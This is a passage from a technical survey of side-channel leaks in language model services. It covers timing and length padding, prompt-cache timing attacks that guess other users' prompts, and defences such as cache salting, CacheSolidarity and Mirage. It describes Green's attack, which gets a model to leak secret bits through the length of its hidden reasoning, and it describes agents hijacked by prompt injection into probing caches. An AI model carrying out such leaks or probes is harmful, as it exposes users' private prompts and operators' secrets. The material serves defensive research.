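Mehta et al. and Sabzi et al. tested their systems on video and web pages. The overheads they measured would probably not carry over to language model streams, because the traffic is so different. A video player downloads a burst of up to 1.7 megabytes and then may request nothing for several seconds, so a constant rate has to be either very wasteful or very slow. A language model produces a few bytes of text every few hundredths of a second until the answer is complete. In the example with 100-millisecond slots,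 a constant rate uses about 5 kilobytes a second, and only while the answer lasts. A more complicated scheme such as NetShaper could save little bandwidth and would leak more.

### Fixed slots or dummy packets?

McDonald and Bar Or considered constant timing but preferred to inject dummy packets at random intervals, because doing so "preserves token delivery speed to users". They also argue that bandwidth usually matters less to providers than delay or computing power.

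Their objection is fair if constant timing means releasing one token per tick. In the example, that turns a 6-second answer into a 15-second one and removes all the user's gain from speculation. The objection is much less persuasive if each tick releases all the waiting tokens, which delays the average token by 15 to 50 milliseconds and hardly changes when the answer ends.

Injection would also use more bandwidth in this case. At two to three times the normal traffic, the example answer would take 112 to 168 kilobytes, compared with 77 for 30-millisecond slots and 29 for 100-millisecond slots. Injection also did little against timing-only attacks in McDonald and Bar Or's simulations.

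One practical advantage of injection is that a provider can add it to an existing stream without holding back any tokens. That could matter for voice assistants or for software that acts on each token immediately. For text that people read, hiding every gap in the answer is worth a delay of a few hundredths of a second.

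## Hiding the length of the answer

A stream of equal packets sent at a fixed rate still stops when the answer ends, so a network observer can measure how long it lasted. Turning streaming off doesn't hide the answer's length, because the wait for the complete answer still grows with the number of tokens.

Response time can reveal the length of an answer because every current model generates text step by step, and some answers need more steps than others. A provider can't switch this leak off as it can caching or speculative decoding, so it can only make short answers look longer.

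### What the length can reveal

The main study of this leak is *Time Will Tell* (Zhang and colleagues, December 2024). Its first attack targets translation. The attacker knows which language a user is translating from and wants to know the target language, which can hint at the user's nationality or ethnicity. For each translation, the attacker calculates two ratios that vary between languages, the bytes of output per token and the bytes of output per byte of input.

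The attacker profiled each language with 1,000 translations, then watched 50 translations by one user and guessed the language from 9 to 12 candidates. With exact token counts, average precision was 82.5% for the model Tower, 77.3% for M2M100 and 80.6% for MBart50. When the researchers put the client in Ohio and the server in Oregon and used response times instead of token counts, precision was almost the same, at 83.2%, 75.8% and 81.3%. With one translation instead of 50, precision for Tower fell to 48%.

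Their second target was software that sorts text into one of two categories and explains its choice. The attacker guessed the category from the number of output tokens, adjusted for the length of the input. Across 12 tasks, the attack on Gemma2-9B had an average precision of 63% to 67%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Developers often put a few worked examples in the prompt. When those examples exaggerated the model's tendency to explain one category at greater length, precision rose to about 79%. With the same kind of examples, precision against GPT-4o was 86.9% on five of the tasks.

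A busy commercial service makes the timing noisier. The correlation between response time and token count was at least 0.987 on the researchers' own hardware, but only 0.37 for GPT-4o. The attacker compensated by sending requests every minute to measure the service's current speed, and the remote attack on GPT-4o still reached 74.7%.

### Hidden reasoning

Many newer models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Providers usually keep this text private, but producing it takes time. *ServeGen* (2025) analyses production traffic in which DeepSeek-R1's reasoning could be four times as long as its answers on average. A 300-token answer might therefore follow 1,200 tokens of reasoning, and a defence that padded only the visible answer would leave most of the delay exposed.

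In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green showed how an attacker might exploit this. The attacker is an ordinary user of an application whose instructions contain a secret that the model must never reveal. The user asks the model to do a trivial calculation if a certain bit of the secret is 0 and a very long one if it is 1, and to give the same visible answer either way. The model keeps the secret out of its answer, but it reasons for longer when the bit is 1.

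Green tried this ten times on each of the eight bits of a secret byte. The length of the reasoning separated the zeros from the ones, and so did the wait for a response, which anyone using a chat window can time. This was a small weekend experiment, and OpenAI told him it could not reproduce the result. Anthropic saw no security implications but said it might warn developers in its documentation. Green doubts there is an easy fix, because a model may have to reason about the secret to check whether a request is safe to think about.

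### Extra tokens or dummy packets

Suppose a provider wants a 300-token answer to look like a 512-token one. At the earlier example's speed of 500 tokens in 6 seconds, the real answer takes 3.6 seconds and the padding must add another 2.5 seconds.

The provider could have the model write 212 more tokens, which the customer's software would discard. This takes about 85 extra decode steps, during which the request occupies a place in the batch and memory on the GPU. The GPU could instead stop processing the request after 3.6 seconds, while the gateway keeps the connection open and sends dummy packets. At one packet every 100 milliseconds, this adds 25 packets, or about 12 kilobytes, and uses no extra GPU time. Dummy packets are much cheaper for a provider worried about network observers, but customers whose requests share the batch may still be able to notice when the request leaves it.

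With streaming, the padding need not delay the reader, because an encrypted marker can tell the customer's software that the answer is complete and the software can ignore everything after it. Without streaming, the server would have to hold the whole answer for the full 6.1 seconds, because an observer would see when it arrived. If the provider adds no defences, however, streaming exposes more detail than a single delivery.

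Dummy packets hide the answer's length only if an observer can't tell them from real ones. If the server sends each token when it is ready and then adds dummies at regular intervals, the change in timing shows where the answer ended. The last real message can also be a different size, because it may carry extra data such as the reason the model stopped. Sending packets of one size at a fixed rate solves both problems.

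The server should also send real and dummy packets through the same code. *Understanding the Privacy-Preserving Potential of HTTP/2 Against Webpage Fingerprinting* (2026) points out that the operating system, not the application, decides how to divide data into network packets. An application therefore can't guarantee a perfectly regular stream, but it can avoid doing anything that would make the operating system treat dummies differently.

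Generated padding can give itself away too. If the filler is repetitive, speculative decoding will guess it easily and the stream will speed up.

The customer's next request can also reveal when the real answer ended. A person who spends ten seconds reading reveals little, but a software agent may call the model again as soon as it has the complete answer. To hide the length, the agent has to wait until the padding finishes. *TraceLab* (2026) describes coding sessions in which agents split each full response into an average of eight steps, so these waits add up.

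### Length buckets

A provider can limit the padding by rounding each length up to one of a few permitted values. As with time buckets, one answer then reveals at most $\log_2 R$ bits, where $R$ is the number of permitted values.

A simple choice is to round up to the next power of two. This never quite doubles the length. In a bucket that covers lengths from $b/2$ to $b$, evenly spread answers have an average length of $3b/4$, so the average cost is

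$$\frac{b}{3b/4} = \frac{4}{3}$$

or about a third more. With a minimum of 64 tokens and a maximum of 4,096, there are seven buckets, and $\log_2 7 \approx 2.8$ bits. Answers below 64 tokens can grow by a larger factor, but they never gain more than 63 tokens.

*Reducing Metadata Leakage from Encrypted Files and Communication with PURBs* (Nikitin, Barman and colleagues, 2018) introduces Padmé, a finer scheme for encrypted files that allows more lengths as sizes increase. It writes the length in binary, keeps the first few digits and rounds up the rest. Between 256 and 512, the permitted lengths are 16 apart. The table compares the options for answers of up to 4,096 tokens. Except in the last row, the average overhead assumes lengths are spread evenly within each bucket.

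| Rule | Permitted lengths | Maximum leak per answer | A 300-token answer becomes | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No padding | 4,096 | 12 bits | 300 | 1× |
| Padmé, from 64 tokens | 81 | 6.3 bits | 304 | 1.02–1.04× |
| Powers of two, from 64 | 7 | 2.8 bits | 512 | 1.33× |
| Powers of four, from 64 | 4 | 2 bits | 1,024 | 1.6× |
| Always the maximum | 1 | 0 bits | 4,096 | 13× for a mean of 311 tokens |

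Padding every answer to the maximum length adds a lot of overhead because most answers are far shorter. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) reports a mean of 311 tokens for answers in ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) reports that most outputs in the production traffic it covers had between 10 and 1,000 tokens. At the example speed, every answer would keep its connection open for 49 seconds instead of an average of 3.7. With dummy packets in 100-millisecond slots, the traffic would come to only about 240 kilobytes per answer, but the gateway would have to handle about 13 times as many open streams.

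A constant length is more practical for an application with a narrow task. If a classifier's explanations never exceed 128 tokens, padding them all to 128 adds little overhead and makes their length uninformative. For translation, Zhang and colleagues estimated how much longer responses would take if every language were slowed to match the slowest. The average increase would be 93% with Tower, which needs about twice as many tokens for Korean as for other languages, but only about 13% with M2M100 and MBart50. The provider would also have to increase the size of the text by 67% to 108%, because the attack uses bytes as well as time.

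When a service uses speculative decoding, responses with the same number of tokens can take different amounts of time, so the service should round up the number of time slots in the stream instead of the number of tokens. With 100-millisecond slots, seven buckets from 8 to 512 slots cover streams of 0.8 to 51 seconds.

### Where buckets fail

Length buckets have the same weakness at their boundaries as time buckets. If a medical classifier writes about 70 tokens for a normal result and 110 for an abnormal one, both lengths round up to 128 and the padding hides the result. If the typical lengths are 50 and 80, they round up to 64 and 128, and an observer can tell the result from a single answer.

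A provider that knows the usual lengths of its answers can choose better padding boundaries. *Optimally Hiding Object Sizes with Constrained Padding* (2021) gives algorithms for finding the padded sizes that reveal the least for a given overhead. The algorithms were tested on software packages and photographs, which have fixed sizes. The length of a model's answer varies from one run to the next, so a provider would have to estimate the distribution of lengths from its own traffic and update the estimate when the model changed.

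Buckets give almost no protection when the attacker can influence the length. In Green's attack, the user can ask for a calculation long enough to push the response into a higher bucket. Each response then reveals one bit of the secret, well within the 2.8-bit limit.

*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar concern. It is a security audit of Private Processing, WhatsApp's system for running AI features such as message summaries without letting Meta read the messages. The auditors imagined a group of Meta engineers training a model to write a much longer response, perhaps using invisible characters, whenever a message contained certain keywords. The engineers could then identify the affected users from the size of the encrypted responses.

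The auditors recommended Padmé in the short term and a strict maximum length in the long term. Padmé would do little against this attack, because a response several times longer would still be padded to a different length. Padding every response to a strict maximum would stop it. The auditors rated the problem low severity, and Meta had not fixed it by the final report in August 2025. Meta agreed that the impact was low, arguing that a sophisticated attack would reveal very little about users the attacker could not identify.

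### Asking the model for equal lengths

An application developer who can't change the server can ask the model to make all its answers the same length. Zhang and colleagues tried this on three of the most vulnerable classification tasks by changing "Provide an explanation" to "Provide a 60-word explanation". The attack's average precision fell from 88.2% to 61.9% for GPT-4o but rose from 79.3% to 80.3% for Gemma2-9B. If the errors are balanced between the two categories, a precision of 61.9% still corresponds to an advantage of about 0.24.

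Models often miss a requested length because they keep track of it poorly. In the experiments in *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026), three small open models made larger errors as the text got longer. Better prompts help somewhat. *Plan-and-Write* (2025) describes a prompt that makes the model plan its answer and count the words. It improved accuracy in five of seven models and reduced the average deviation from the target by up to 37.6%. Another method, in *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025), has the model insert countdown markers as it writes, which an application would have to remove before showing the answer. Even answers with exactly the same word count would vary somewhat in token count, because some words need more tokens than others.

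In the *Plan-and-Write* tests, a language model rated the answers as equal or better in quality. But the tests did not measure whether one length suits every question. A simple question may need ten words and a complicated one 500, so a fixed length would add filler to some answers and cut useful detail from others. Generating the filler also takes GPU time, unlike sending dummy packets. Equal lengths make more sense for short explanations than for general chat.

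Developers can also adjust the examples in the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues gave Gemma2-9B longer sample explanations for the category it usually explained briefly, the attack's average precision fell to 55%, though it was still 75% on one task. The examples can overcorrect, so that the category once explained briefly gets the longer explanations and the attacker can still use the difference.

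### Bills and usage data

Services that charge by the token normally report the number of tokens with each answer. The count is encrypted in transit, so a network observer can't read it. But anyone with access to the application's logs or detailed billing records can, and so can an ordinary user if the application passes it on.

The figures can include hidden reasoning tokens. One API response in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) lists 2,624 of them. OpenAI charges for these as output, although the customer never sees them. An application that forwards this number would give an attacker like Green's a more precise measurement than timing could, even if the provider padded the stream.

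Generated padding also complicates billing. If the provider charges for the extra tokens, customers pay for text they discard. *CoIn* (2025) warns that providers could already inflate bills by adding worthless tokens to hidden reasoning, and customers would find it hard to distinguish padding from this kind of fraud. If the provider charges only for the real tokens, the bill reveals the real length. Dummy packets add nothing to the bill because they contain no tokens, but the usage data still show the true count. The developer can remove that count before forwarding the answer to users, and can restrict access to the logs for each request.

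## Separating the prompt caches of different customers

If a service shares its prefix cache between customers, one customer can learn what others have sent by timing the answers to their own prompts. Padding and fixed-rate sending don't protect against this, because the attacker can read the answers they are timing.

### Guessing a prompt piece by piece

Yan and Zhang describe the usual attack. An attacker who knows how a prompt begins, perhaps because an application uses a public template, sends that beginning followed by a guess at the next word. If a victim has recently sent the same text, the server finds a slightly longer prefix in its cache and answers slightly sooner. The attacker then adds that word to the known beginning and guesses the next one.

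If a secret consists of four words with 1,000 possibilities each, guessing it one word at a time takes at most 4,000 attempts, while guessing it all at once could take $1{,}000^4 = 10^{12}$.

Guessing a cached prompt one token at a time is difficult because each additional matching token saves very little time, less than 0.08 milliseconds on the L40S GPU that Sun and Xiao tested. Some caches also store prefixes in blocks (16 tokens long in Sun and Xiao's tests), so a guess produces no extra hit until it matches a whole block.

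Some attacks use the order of the answers instead. If the server gives priority to requests with the longest cached prefix, the attacker can send many candidates together and see which answer comes back first. *CachePrune*, by Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), says that PromptPeek, an attack several of them published in 2025, uses this signal. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, by Chu, Shen and colleagues (2025), includes a comparison in which PromptPeek succeeded 95% to 99% of the time and needed 148 to 306 requests per token. EarlyBird, the attack by Song and colleagues, succeeded 89% of the time with about 113 requests per token.

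Yan and Zhang ran EarlyBird and two other attacks on their own servers, letting the attacker clear the cache. InputSnatch looks for a person's name and condition, and OptiLeak uses the order of responses. The table shows how often each attack succeeded within 10,000 guesses against an undefended server.

| Attack | Target | Model with 14 billion parameters | 8 billion | 1.8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
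| EarlyBird | One hidden token | 92.4% | 33.4% | 6.2% |
| InputSnatch | Name and condition | 59.4% | 34.2% | 0% |
| OptiLeak | One sensitive token | 68.8% | 81.8% | 67.6% |

The two attacks that use the time to first token work better on larger models, which take longer to process a prompt and so save more time on a cache hit. OptiLeak works on all three models because the order of responses can reveal a hit even when the time saved is tiny.

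### An audit of commercial services

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 API providers in September and October 2024. From one account, they sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, which nobody else could plausibly have sent. From a second account, they then sent a prompt with the same first 95% and measured the time to the first token. They compared 250 of these times with 250 for entirely new prompts, and attributed a difference to caching only if chance would produce it less than once in 100 million tests. Each test cost at most about $8.

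"Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs" found caching at eight providers and sharing between unrelated customers at seven of them: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, the sharing affected an embedding model, which converts text into lists of numbers for search, but not the chat model tested. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared their caches only within an organisation, which matched the two companies' documentation.

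With a single measurement, the AUPRC for detecting cache hits was mostly around 80%, compared with 50% for guessing, but it fell towards 50% as the prompt or the shared prefix got shorter. Gu and colleagues couldn't reliably detect one additional token, so they couldn't reconstruct prompts. They also doubt that EarlyBird threatens real services, because its test ran without network delays, relied on knowledge of the likely prompts and cleared the cache between measurements.

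The more realistic danger is an attacker who already has most of the text. They might check whether a competitor has uploaded a particular contract, or fill in a short blank in a known form. Checking for the contract takes only one correct guess, and the long match makes the time difference easy to detect.

Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the providers before publishing them, and at least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations. Anthropic has since narrowed cache sharing from the organisation to the workspace, a division within an organisation. The table lists policies reported by *CacheSolidarity* and, for DeepSeek, by Gu and colleagues.

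| Service | Who shares a cache |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Members of an organisation |
| Anthropic | Members of a workspace |
| Azure OpenAI | Users of a subscription |
| Amazon Bedrock | Users of an account |
| Google Vertex AI | Users of a project |
| DeepSeek | Nobody; each user has their own |
| vLLM, run by the operator | Everyone, unless the operator separates them |

### Three ways to isolate an account

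A provider can isolate accounts by salting the cache keys. In a cache that stores blocks, the server looks up each block by a key, which it can compute from the block's tokens $b_i$ and the previous key:

$$k_0 = s, \qquad k_i = H(k_{i-1}, b_i)$$

Here $H$ is a hash function, which turns its input into a practically unique number, and $s$ is the salt, a value that differs between accounts. Changing the salt changes every key that follows, so accounts that send identical prompts never share cached blocks. vLLM's developers added an optional salt after a public security advisory about this leak in 2025.

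The salt has to come from the provider's gateway or be impossible to guess. If customers can choose their own salts, an attacker who learns a victim's salt can use it to probe that victim's cache.

Partitioning has the same effect. The server keeps a separate index of stored prefixes for each user and searches only the sender's. An application developer can also get this protection without the provider's help by starting each prompt with a long random identifier for the user, so that prompts from different users have no common prefix.

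All of these methods work by making the attacker's probe a real cache miss. The server processes the full prompt, so it saves no time that would need hiding, either in the probe's own response or in the requests queued behind it. In Yan and Zhang's tests, partitioning and salts cut the success rate of every attack to 1% or less. But an honest customer who sends the same text also gets a miss, so the GPU repeats work whose result is already in memory.

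### What isolation costs

The cost depends on how much reuse crosses accounts. Suppose everyone shares one cache and a fraction $c$ of all prompt tokens comes from it. The GPUs then have to process only $1-c$ of the tokens. If isolation reduces the cached fraction to $c_a$, a fully loaded service keeps roughly this share of its throughput:

$$\frac{1-c}{1-c_a}$$

This simple estimate agrees closely with Sun and Xiao's measurements on two instances. In their first workload, most requests continued an earlier conversation, so most reuse stayed within an account. In the second, more of the reuse came from documents that several accounts used.

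| Workload | Cached with full sharing | Cached with isolation by account | Estimated throughput kept | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly conversations | 61.8% | 59.7% | 0.948 | 0.945 |
| More shared documents | 56.8% | 46.1% | 0.801 | 0.802 |

A provider could also give every request a fresh salt, which would prevent all cache reuse. By the same formula, the service would keep 38% of its throughput on the first workload and 43% on the second.

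Reuse varies even more in other collections of prompts. Chu and colleagues found that in one set of long conversations, 31.5% of the cached material was reusable by the same user and another 9.5% by other users. In ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, the figures were 7.1% and 25.5%. In a third set, where many users sent prompts for the same tasks, they were 0% and 63.1%. If these percentages are shares of all tokens and can be added together, giving each user a separate cache would keep about 86%, 73% and 37% of a shared cache's throughput in the three sets.

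Isolating each customer's cache also makes customers wait longer for a response. Yan and Zhang sent public prompts from 500 simulated users to a 14-billion-parameter model and found that isolation raised the median time to first token by 44% to 46%. With an 8-billion-parameter model on a busier server, full sharing handled about 1.6 times as many requests per second as isolation. Chu and colleagues found that isolation raised the time to first token by 2.3% to 8.9% for Llama-2-13B and by 8.3% to 38.9% for Llama-2-70B. The increase reached 118% for DeepSeek-R1 in a test with long conversations.

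These figures come from workloads in which different users sent a lot of identical text. Gu and colleagues expect isolation by user to keep much of the benefit of caching, because two users rarely send prompts with the same long beginning. That seems reasonable for private conversations but not for an application that puts the same 8,000 tokens of instructions before every question. Isolation by organisation would keep most of the benefit for such an application if its developer sends all the requests from one account.

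### Sharing text that looks harmless

A provider can recover some of the lost cache reuse by letting customers share cache entries for text that contains no secrets. The simplest rule is to share only the operator's own instructions and keep everything users write private. Chu and colleagues tested this rule with instructions of about 8,192 tokens and found it slightly faster than their more elaborate system, SafeKV. Under this rule, the provider also doesn't have to judge which text is private, but it can't share cache entries for documents that users supply.

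SafeKV tries to share cache blocks that contain no private information. It marks every new block as private, so only its creator can reuse it, and checks the text in the background. It first uses fixed patterns to find things such as email addresses and identity numbers. A small language model then checks the text that the patterns did not flag, and the large model that serves customers reviews cases where the small model has low confidence. If a block passes, everyone can reuse it.

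Checking a prompt takes about 0.1 milliseconds with the patterns and about 113 to 125 milliseconds with the small model. Fewer than 8% of requests need the large model. These checks use GPU time but do not delay the answer. In the test with long conversations on DeepSeek-R1, compared with full sharing, isolation increased the time to first token by 118% and SafeKV increased it by 34%. SafeKV's throughput was 1.36 to 2.66 times as high as with isolation.

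The protection depends on the classifier's accuracy. The small model was about 97% accurate on short prompts with obvious personal details, but only roughly 50% accurate on longer prompts where context mattered. The large model could raise that above 90%, but prompts that the small model confidently misclassifies never reach it. CacheSolidarity tested its own version of SafeKV and found that it missed secrets in about 3% of prompts. Examples included one user's job in the only bakery in the city and another's weekly collection of insulin.

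SafeKV also monitors how many different users reuse a block and makes the block private again if the pattern looks suspicious. Chu and colleagues define a suspicious pattern inconsistently, as a high ratio of users to hits in their design but a low ratio in their security analysis. Under either rule, the monitor reacts only after the attacker has had at least one hit, which may be all they need.

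Even with a perfect classifier, a private name in the opening line would prevent ordinary prefix caching from reusing the 20 pages that follow. Wu and colleagues' system, CachePrune, removes the private tokens and stores the stretches of text between them. Later prompts can reuse those stretches wherever they appear.

Reusing text from later in a prompt is harder than reusing a prefix, because a token's stored keys and values depend on the text before it. CachePrune therefore looks for stretches of at least 128 tokens in which the tokens attend more to text inside the stretch than to text before it. When a later prompt contains the same stretch, the server reuses most of the stored keys and values and recomputes them for the 25% of tokens that depend most on the earlier text. Finding the matches takes 8.3 milliseconds for a 10,000-token prompt.

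The values CachePrune reuses are only approximately right, so answers can change slightly. The score for matching the reference answers fell from 0.30 to 0.28 on one set of questions and from 0.25 to 0.23 on another, but did not change on meeting summaries. The average time to first token fell from 0.8–1.7 seconds to 0.27–0.71 seconds. However, Wu and colleagues compared CachePrune with a service that reused nothing, even between requests from the same user. They also sent each prompt just after a near-copy with different private details, so there was far more to reuse than in ordinary traffic.

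In simulated attacks with unlimited guesses, the attacker could not directly recover any token that CachePrune had marked as private, but guessed 2.2% of these tokens exactly and 6.4% approximately from the surrounding text. Any private token that the detector missed was directly exposed. Unmarked text also remains open to probing, so an attacker may learn that somebody asked about a rare disease even if they cannot recover the patient's name.

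### Blocking reuse after the first shared prefix

CacheSolidarity tracks who reuses cached text, so it doesn't need to classify the text. Each block in the cache records the user who created it and has a flag, which is initially off. When a different user reuses blocks, the system flags the last block the two users share. From then on, users can reuse cached blocks past the flagged one only if they created the block that comes next.

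Suppose Alice sends a standard letter template followed by her name, and Bob sends the same template followed by his. Bob's request reuses the cached template, and the system flags the template's last block. If a third user sends the template followed by "Alice", their request can reuse the template but not the block with her name, so a correct guess takes as long as a wrong one.

The check takes about 0.004 milliseconds per request and adds 32 bytes of memory per block. Another component, which takes 0.003 milliseconds, turns the protection off when the server is so busy that hits and misses take similar times. On the workloads in *CacheSolidarity*, the system achieved up to 70% more cache reuse than isolation by user and kept the time to first token close to that of full sharing. It loses some harmless reuse, because two users who share only the opening of a document can prevent a third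 from reusing the rest.

Sun and Xiao built their own version of the defence and attacked it with probes that extended a template other accounts had already shared. The attacker tried to identify the victim's prompt among eight candidates, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. The attack succeeded 12.8% of the time on one instance and 12.1% on two, compared with 31.3% and 23.8% without a defence.

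This test did not cover the system's main weakness, which is that the first user to reuse someone else's text always gets a cache hit. An attacker who guesses correctly before anyone else has shared the template therefore learns the secret. The system also can't protect the first block of a prompt, because there is no earlier block to flag. In simulations on four collections of real prompts, an attacker could recover the secret on the first try in 1.5% to 5% of cases, and another 0.01% to 1.35% of prompts had secrets in the first block.

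These percentages apply to an attacker who has to guess unknown details. Someone who has a copy of a contract and wants to check whether a rival has uploaded it would normally be right on the first try. CacheSolidarity offers little protection against that attack unless another user has already reused the contract's opening.

PrivKV-Sched instead limits the number of cache hits between customers, an approach that Sun and Xiao list among earlier defences. Yan and Zhang point out that a limit on hits doesn't restrict an attacker's wrong guesses. If only correct guesses count, a limit of ten hits could still let someone confirm ten successive pieces of a secret.

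### Leaks inside one account

Isolating caches by account is enough only if everyone using an account is allowed to know what the others send. This is often untrue when a company resells access to a model. The gateway OpenRouter, for example, passes its customers' requests to many providers. By default it uses its own credentials, so a provider treats all these customers as one organisation and lets them share a cache.

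*CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested three major providers through OpenRouter and detected cache sharing between separate OpenRouter accounts at all three. The sharing did not occur when customers went directly to the provider or gave OpenRouter their own keys. Fahey recommends that OpenRouter isolate each user and that providers offer gateways finer controls.

Customers may not know which accounts their requests pass through. Sun and Xiao cite CacheTracer, which uses prefix caches to find hidden dependencies between resellers. *KeyPooling* (2026) notes that OpenAI's terms prohibit reselling accounts and transferring keys but allow customers to build products for their own users. These products can have the same problem if they send every user's requests from one account.

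AI agents create a similar risk within a single company. An agent sends requests without anyone reviewing them, and a web page or email it reads may contain hidden instructions from an attacker. Those instructions could make the agent test guesses about other prompts sent with the same API key and send the results to the attacker. Anyone who steals the key could run the same tests directly.

Sun and Xiao measured leakage within an account by sending probes from the victim's own account. For cache hits on 7,168 tokens, the 95% upper bound on the attacker's advantage was 0.263 with isolation by account and 0.285 when everyone shared the cache, a difference within measurement error. The attacker picked the victim's prompt from eight candidates 27.7% of the time with isolation and 28.3% without it, so isolation gave no measurable protection inside the account.

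The straightforward remedy is to share each cache among fewer people. Gu and colleagues suggest that a company create separate organisations for departments that shouldn't see each other's data. An application can also give each user or conversation its own salt if the provider allows it. vLLM and SGLang accept a salt with each request, and Fireworks offers isolation keys. The application's server should choose the salt, because an agent that could set its own might be tricked into using someone else's.

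In Sun and Xiao's conversation workload, 89% of the reusable tokens came from earlier in the same conversation. A separate salt for each conversation would therefore reduce the cached share only from 61.8% to about 55%. The service would keep roughly 85% of its throughput, compared with 94.5% for isolation by account. The loss would be much larger for an application with lengthy standing instructions and short conversations, because the GPUs would have to reprocess the instructions for every new conversation.

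## Delaying the first token so a cache hit looks like a miss

Separate caches make the GPU repeat work it has already done. A provider can instead keep one shared cache and have the gateway delay responses that a cache hit made ready early. This preserves throughput, but customers lose the faster response.

Yan and Zhang built Mirage, the most thoroughly tested defence of this kind, as an addition to the serving engine SGLang. It serves cache hits at full speed and delays answers only when an account seems to be guessing someone else's text.

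### Why the whole answer has to move

Suppose the first token of a cache hit is ready after 150 milliseconds, and the model then produces a token every 30 milliseconds. If the gateway holds only the first token until 418 milliseconds, eight more are ready by then and all nine go out together. On a real miss, the gateway would send one token and then the next about 30 milliseconds later, so the burst reveals the hit.

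Mirage avoids the burst by delaying every token by the same amount. Let $a_i$ be the time at which token $i$ reaches the gateway, counted from the arrival of the request, and let $\tau$ be the target time for the first token. The gateway calculates one delay $D$ and releases each token at time $e_i$:

$$D = \max(0,\ \tau - a_1), \qquad e_i = a_i + D$$

In the example, $D$ is 268 milliseconds. The first token leaves at 418 milliseconds and the second at 448. The delay doesn't change the gaps between tokens, so the answer finishes 268 milliseconds later than it otherwise would.

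### Counting the attacker's guesses

An attacker usually has to try many different guesses after the same opening. Yan and Zhang expect that honest customers won't do this, so Mirage counts how many different texts each user sends after a protected opening.

It divides a prompt into the protected opening, called the metered prefix, and the rest, called the continuation. The gateway stores a hash of each continuation. A new continuation raises the user's score for that prefix, but an exact repeat does not. Wrong guesses count as much as right ones. The gateway keeps the scores in ordinary memory, so an attacker can't reset them by flooding the GPU's cache.

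If $t$ seconds have passed since the last request, the new score is

$$S_{\text{new}} = 0.995^{\,t}\, S_{\text{old}} + \omega\varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is 1 for a new continuation and 0 for a repeat. The weight $\omega$, from 0 to 1, says how sensitive the prefix is. Each logged-in user has a separate score for each prefix, and all anonymous users share one.

If the new score is at most 1, the gateway sends the answer immediately. If it is higher, the gateway delays the user's answers under that prefix, both hits and misses. With a weight of 1, the first new continuation brings the score to exactly 1 and is answered without delay. A second one soon afterwards raises it to almost 2 and triggers the delay.

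Yan and Zhang's settings are stricter than the one free guess per period of decay that they describe. Part of the score from the first guess remains until it becomes too small for the computer to represent. Until then, the next new continuation brings the total above 1, however long the user waits. This also affects honest users, because a second, different question about the same document counts as a new continuation.

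A threshold of 1.5 would match their description more closely and is within the range they allow. A user could then get a full-speed response to a second new continuation after 138 seconds, and to another every 219 seconds after that. Honest users would see fewer delays, but a patient attacker would get almost 400 undelayed guesses a day.

### Predicting how long a miss would take

The target must increase with prompt length, because longer prompts take longer to process. Mirage assumes that a miss takes $a + bL$ milliseconds for a prompt of $L$ tokens, where $a$ is the fixed overhead and $b$ is the extra time per token. It continually refits both numbers to recent requests that had nothing in the cache, and records the difference between each request's actual and predicted times.

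Let $R$ be the 97% quantile of those errors, so that 97% of recent misses took no more than $R$ milliseconds longer than predicted. If $R$ is positive, the target is

$$\tau = 1.2\,(a + bL + R) + \text{jitter}$$

The factor of 1.2 is a safety margin, and the jitter is a random delay of up to 10 milliseconds. An answer that is ready before the target time is held until then, and one that is ready later goes out at once. Yan and Zhang describe the target in their overview as a random draw from the miss times, but the version they tested uses this high quantile.

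For example, a clinic's prompts might begin with a short opening and the patient's name, followed by a standard form of almost 3,000 tokens. An attacker who knows everything except the name sends a prompt with a guessed name. If the guess matches a name in a recent prompt, the server can reuse its earlier processing of the whole form and answers after 150 milliseconds. Otherwise, it has to process the form again, which takes about 330 milliseconds.

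The attacker's first guess is wrong. That guess raises the score to 1, so the gateway sends the answer without added delay after 330 milliseconds, and the attacker learns that this name was not in the cache. Ten seconds later, the attacker tries the right name. The score becomes $0.995^{10} + 1 \approx 1.95$, so the gateway must delay the answer. With $a = 50$, $b = 0.09$, $L = 3{,}000$ and $R = 25$, the target is $1.2 \times 345 = 414$ milliseconds, plus 4 milliseconds of jitter. The gateway delays the whole answer by 268 milliseconds.

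A third guess is wrong, and its answer is ready after 330 milliseconds. The gateway holds this answer too, for about 88 milliseconds, so the attacker sees nearly the same response time for the right name and the wrong one.

### Results against known attacks

Yan and Zhang ran the same three attacks against Mirage as against the undefended server. On the 14-billion-parameter model, Mirage cut EarlyBird's success rate from 92.4% to 0.2% and InputSnatch's from 59.4% to 0.4%. Neither attack succeeded more than 0.4% of the time on the two smaller models. OptiLeak never succeeded, because Mirage also shuffles the order of responses.

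The next table shows the median time to first token for a cached, sensitive prompt on the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Setting | One ordinary request | The same request during an attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 149 ms | 151 ms |
| Mirage | 150 ms | 418 ms |
| Delaying every sensitive request | 417 ms | 416 ms |

Mirage allows a guess before it starts delaying responses, so it adds almost no wait to a customer's first request. A rule without that allowance makes the customer wait 417 milliseconds every time. Mirage's bookkeeping takes about 6.4 microseconds per request, and its scores for 10,000 prefixes fit in about 35 megabytes of ordinary memory.

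At high load, Mirage handled almost exactly as many requests per second as the undefended server, and about 1.6 times as many as isolation by customer. The gateway delayed only 5% of the traffic in that test, but delaying a larger share should not reduce throughput much, because holding an answer uses no GPU time.

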